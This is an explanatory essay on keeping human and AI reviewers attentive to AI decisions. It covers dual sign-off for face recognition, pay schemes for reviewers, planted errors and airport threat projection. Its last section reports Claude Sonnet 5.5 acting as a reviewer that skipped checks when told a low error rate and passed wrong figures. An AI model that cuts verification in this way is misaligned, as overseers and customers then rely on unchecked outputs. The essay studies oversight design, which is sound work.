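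One objection to the rule is that face recognition software's errors are especially likely to fool both reviewers. The Dutch criminal database held pictures of 868,900 people in December 2023. Even if the person in the footage isn't among them, a search is likely to find someone who looks very similar. Both reviewers then see the same misleading resemblance and may make the same mistake. A second reviewer can still help by spotting a scar or the shape of an ear that the first missed.

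A second objection is that two approvals can make a weak match look reliable. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police adopted what they called three independent sign-offs. Under one procedure, an examiner must corroborate a lead with another examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign (Detroit Police Department, 2020). In a later outline, a second analyst reviews the first's results, and a supervisor then reviews any match the second analyst supports (Detroit Police Department, 2024). Each reviewer after the first knows that a colleague has already approved the match, so the three judgments are not fully independent.

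Deadline Detroit reports that between Williams's arrest and the settlement of his lawsuit, the city's police wrongly arrested two other people because of faulty use of facial recognition. These arrests don't show that the sign-offs failed, because officers may have made them before the policy existed or without following it. Police can also misuse a match that reviewers handled properly, for instance by treating it as proof instead of a lead.

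Delay is a more serious objection to the rule when identification is live than when police search old footage. If a camera identifies a wanted person at a railway station, that person may be gone before a second reviewer checks the match. But the Dutch police had at least three experts examine each of the 499 faces they recognised in 2024, about two per working day. Countries that want to use the exception could reserve it for urgent cases and keep the second check for ordinary investigations, where it would rarely cause a harmful delay.

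## Paying reviewers when the AI is almost always right

If a bank's AI gets one loan decision in 500 wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.8% of the time, so paying them for accuracy gives them almost no reason to read. The more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to get people to check it properly, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might rationally respond by delaying a better AI, using it without checks, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

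### Why the pay has to grow as errors become rarer

Suppose the bank pays a reviewer R for every decision that turns out to be correct and nothing for a wrong one. The AI errs with probability p. Reading a file costs the reviewer k in effort and catches a share d of errors. A reviewer who doesn't read earns R with probability 1 − p, and one who does earns it with probability 1 − p(1 − d). Reading therefore adds p × d × R to expected pay, and is worthwhile only if

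R ≥ k/(p × d).

In the first loan example, a twelve-minute check cost the reviewer $9.60 of effort and caught 80% of errors, so R has to be at least $12/p.

| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct decision | Average payout per application |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $600 | $598 |
| 0.2% | $6,000 | $5,998 |
| 0.02% | $60,000 | $59,998 |

The bank pays $598 for $9.60 worth of effort because nearly all of the money rewards the AI's accuracy rather than the reviewer's. Verifying only a sample of decisions doesn't make this cheaper, because if the bank checks one decision in ten, R has to be ten times as large to give the reviewer the same incentive.

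Fining reviewers instead would avoid most of the expense. A reviewer who loses $600 for each undetected error has the same incentive to read applications as one who gains $600 for each correct decision, and a careful reviewer would lose only $2.40 per application on average. That average stays the same as the AI improves, but the fine for a single mistake rises to $60,000, which few employees could pay. The paradox applies to organisations that can withhold a reward but can't collect a large penalty.

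It also matters only if the check is worth doing. As the first loan example showed, the twelve-minute check costs more than it saves when the AI errs 0.2% of the time and an error costs $5,000. But if an error costs $100,000, perhaps because it leads to a discrimination lawsuit, the same check prevents an average loss of $160. The check is then well worth doing, but the bank can't afford to pay for it by rewarding accuracy.

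Knowing where the AI is likely to fail would reduce the pay needed. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all of the AI's errors fall among the tenth of applicants who are self-employed, an overall error rate of 0.2% means a rate of 2% in that group. The bank could have people check only those files, and the pay needed would fall from $6,000 to $600.

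### Cleverer ways to pay for accuracy

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li ask whether a more elaborate scheme could do better. They consider any rule that pays a reviewer more when more of their final answers are correct, including spot checks, targets for a whole batch, and payment for agreeing with other reviewers.

If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, sustaining a given level of effort costs at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. Under the wider class of rules, a reviewer who doesn't mind risk must still receive at least D × log(1/p) on average, where D is another constant. This minimum grows without limit as p falls, but much more slowly than C/p. Each tenfold fall in p adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying the minimum by ten.

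The logarithm comes from how steeply pay has to rise with accuracy. When the AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer's extra care can raise accuracy only a tenth as much as when the AI is 90% accurate, so each extra point of accuracy has to raise pay ten times as much. Adding up these increases from low accuracy to almost perfect accuracy gives log(1/p).

Paying reviewers to agree with each other doesn't require the bank to know the right answer, but it gives them little reason to read. Suppose the AI errs 2% of the time and a colleague reads carefully. A reviewer who doesn't read will agree with the colleague 98.4% of the time, and one who does will agree 99.4% of the time. If the colleague doesn't read either, the two agree on everything, and starting to read can only cause disagreements and lower the reviewer's pay.

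The impossibility proof, however, only rules out a single payment rule that works at every error rate. A bank that knows its AI's error rate can pay only for the reviewer's improvement on it. At an error rate of 0.2%, the 10,000 files a reviewer handles in about a year start with 20 errors on average, and careful reading leaves about four. The bank could pay the reviewer $6,750 for each error below 20, and nothing if 20 or more remain. The reviewer would then do best by reading every file, and the bank would pay about $10.80 per file.

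That is far less than $6,000, but the bank has to find every remaining error in a year's files and know the error rate. If a software update halved the rate without the bank noticing, a reviewer who read nothing would earn about $67,500. The bank also needs larger batches as errors become rarer, or luck will affect the number of remaining errors far more than the reviewer's work does.

### Planting errors and paying people to find them

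Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. With a small probability ρ (rho), the bank replaces the AI's answer with one it knows is wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for correcting it. The reviewer can't tell which files contain planted errors without reading them, so has a reason to read them all.

Let e be the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1. It gives a chance q(e) of catching an error and costs c(e), and μ(b) is the value that the reviewer places on the bonus. The reviewer stops where a little more effort would add as much to the expected bonus as it costs:

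ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this equation, so effort no longer falls as the AI improves. In the simplest case, the chance of catching an error equals effort and effort costs e²/2, which gives

e = ρ × μ(b).

Effort equals the planting rate times the bonus. Suppose one unit of cost is $20, so a perfect check costs half a unit, or $10. If 5% of files contain a planted error and the bonus is 16 units, or $320, then e = 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and, if the two kinds are equally hard to spot, 80% of natural ones. The bank pays an average of $12.80 per file in bonuses whether the AI errs once in 50 decisions or once in 50,000. Planting errors twice as often would halve the bonus needed, but reviewers would spend twice as much time on files that need no decision.

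The bank could also reward reviewers for catching the AI's own errors. The theorem doesn't cover this scheme, because the payment depends on what the AI got wrong and not only on whether the final answer is right. For the twelve-minute check, the bank would pay an average of only about $9.60 per file. But with an error rate of 0.02%, it would have to pay $60,000 per catch, and a full-time reviewer would make one catch about every seven months. Planting errors would let the bank pay smaller bonuses more often. The bank would also know the right answer to each planted error in advance, so it wouldn't have to wait years to see whether a loan defaults.

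The paper's experiments are simulations in which software stood in for the human workers and chose its effort by the model's own formula. One experiment estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election, and another how two properties of proteins were related. For the same statistical precision, the new method cost about 80% less than the alternatives in the survey task and about 70% less in the protein task.

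The method also decided which cases to send to a human, so the savings don't come from planted errors alone. It still beat the alternatives when the simulated workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the effort that the formula predicted. But no people took part, so these results don't show whether real reviewers would respond to the bonus.

### What changes with a second reviewer

Yin and colleagues model the effort of one reviewer at a time, so any conclusion about two reviewers is an inference from their model.

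If the bank pays both reviewers for a correct final decision, the second reviewer's work matters only when the AI errs and the first reviewer misses it. If the first catches 80% of errors, the second faces an error rate only a fifth as high as the AI's, and needs five times as much pay to keep reading. The first is in the same position if the second reads carefully. With an AI error rate of 2%, a planting rate of 5% and the twelve-minute check, everyone will keep reading only if each receives at least:

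| Reviewers | Shared pay per correct decision | Individual bonus per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $240 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $240 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $240 |

The individual bonus, like any reward for a person's own catches, doesn't have to rise as reviewers are added, whatever the shape of their cost of effort. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that two reviewers on this bonus both miss is the product of their miss rates, or 4%, so together they catch 96%. The second reviewer adds $9.60 per file in bonuses, and the same planted file can test both reviewers.

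If the bank instead pays everyone whenever somebody finds the planted error, free-riding returns, and two reviewers need $1,200 each. The reviewers also have to work separately, or one could find the error and tell the other. If they work in sequence, the first will remove most planted errors before the second sees them, so the bank has to send the files with planted errors to the second reviewer regardless of what the first decided.

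A bank that prefers not to pay bonuses might get part of the effect from scores alone, since people in the Berlin experiments loafed less when they merely expected individual feedback.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require such a system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low may have to take remedial training, which is a sanction rather than a bonus like the one in Yin and colleagues.

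It is hard to learn from airports whether the fake threats help screeners find real ones, because real ones are so rare. The best evidence comes from the laboratory. The tendency to miss rare targets is called the "low-prevalence effect", and it has proved hard to reduce. It may also have affected the students who inspected circuit boards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that studies disagree even about whether having a second person search reduces the effect.

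In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 images with feedback, all or half of which contained a T. The students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary images during that part, and false alarms stayed rare. The students earned course credit, not a bonus for each catch, so planted errors seem to help people notice targets as well as giving them a reason to look.

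But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter Becker and colleagues planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew the students' gaze towards similar-looking items but didn't make them inspect more items. The students seemed to improve because they believed targets were common, not because of the feedback. If loan reviewers behave the same way, a bank that plants only forged payslips may make its reviewers better at catching those but not inflated house valuations.

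### How planted errors can go wrong

The incentive depends on the chance a reviewer assigns to an ordinary file containing a planted error. In the $320 example, if reviewers can partly spot the planted files and put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, they will catch 64% of natural errors instead of 80%. If they can always tell before reading, they will read only the planted files. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that somebody later corrected, since these look like the AI's other mistakes. Invented errors are easier to produce in bulk, but an income wrong by $50 may not be worth correcting, and one wrong by $5 million is obvious.

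Airport screeners say they sometimes recognise a fake threat because it looks artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this matters with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from a large European airport. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Screeners were better at detecting threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items, but it made no clear difference when a threat seemed to pass through another object. Without the oddly angled threats, the airport's miss rate for fake threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

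So the flaws make the screeners look only slightly better than they are. A bigger worry is that screeners who look for flaws will overlook real bombs, which have none. The experiment couldn't test this because every threat in it was fake. Airports can at least reduce the flaws, which appeared in about 7% of images of bags but 45% of images of loose items in a tray.

Rewarding catches also invites false alarms. A reviewer who objects to every file without reading any would collect every planted bonus, an average of $12 per file if 5% of files contain a planted error with a $240 bonus. The model leaves this out because it assumes reviewers never overturn a correct answer, but real reviewers do, including AI ones. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), one language model reviewed another's answers to 1,000 questions and corrected 98 errors, but turned 122 correct answers into wrong ones.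 The bank should pay the bonus only to reviewers who say what is wrong with the file. It could also include some files it knows to be correct and deduct money from anyone who overturns them.

The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a customer. If 50 of 1,000 files contain a planted error and a reviewer misses 20% of these errors, ten false decisions pass review. An AI with an error rate of 0.2% would add fewer than one undetected error of its own. If the bank's software failed to withdraw the planted decisions, the test would do far more harm than the AI. Copies of old, closed applications are safer than altered answers on live ones, though a reviewer may recognise the copies by their dates. Making convincing copies and reviewing them also takes staff time.

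### Reviewers who stop checking all at once

Several models from 2026 suggest that people may stop checking an AI suddenly, rather than gradually, as it improves. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. As in the contracting paradox, the worker's gain from verifying is proportional to the AI's error rate. Two workers can have almost the same ability, yet one verifies the AI's output and the other passes it on unread. A better AI can also make some workers less useful to their employer.

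Workers in this model who find an error also have to redo the task themselves, which gives them another reason not to look. At the loan desk, a reviewer who objects may face an hour of extra paperwork, and the bank could remove that deterrent without planting errors.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly finds a level of AI proficiency above which a worker makes no effort. Below that level, effort falls as the AI gets better, and if the AI is unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh the AI's help.

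Reviewers can also use AI to hide that they haven't checked the work. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models academics who review papers for journals. As long as AI is poor at writing reviews, only conscientious people accept an invitation, and they all do the work. Once AI can produce a plausible report, everyone accepts, but some submit the AI's report without evaluating the paper. The journal can recruit more reviewers but learns less from them. A bank that asks its reviewers for written reasons faces the same problem. A planted error would expose a reviewer who submits the AI's reasons without checking only if their AI missed the error too.

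In Lijo's model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers who do respond to the stakes check less as the AI improves, which exactly cancels the improvement until the AI is good enough that they stop checking. For example, when the loan reviewer bears the whole $5,000 loss and pays $10 per unit of effort, about 0.2% of applications end up wrong whether the AI errs on 2% of them or 1%. The better AI saves the reviewer effort without reducing the mistakes that reach customers.

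Lijo, an independent researcher, also tested how an AI reviewer responds to a stated error rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an undetected error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

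When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of reviews involved no checking. At 5%, the reviewer checked everything in just over half of reviews, and at 10% or more, in all of them. The reviewer rarely chose anything in between, although three lookups were enough to catch about half the errors.

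The reviewer was much less reliable when it was given the wrong error rate. When 30% of briefs contained errors, it let none through if it was given the correct rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the same problem in human workers, whose mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability can determine whether a better AI improves the final result.

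An AI that follows the prices in its instructions is weak evidence about how people behave. But the test does show that a detection rate depends heavily on which errors someone plants. When the reviewer made at least one lookup, it caught 89% of the figures that Lijo had copied from another company in the same brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.
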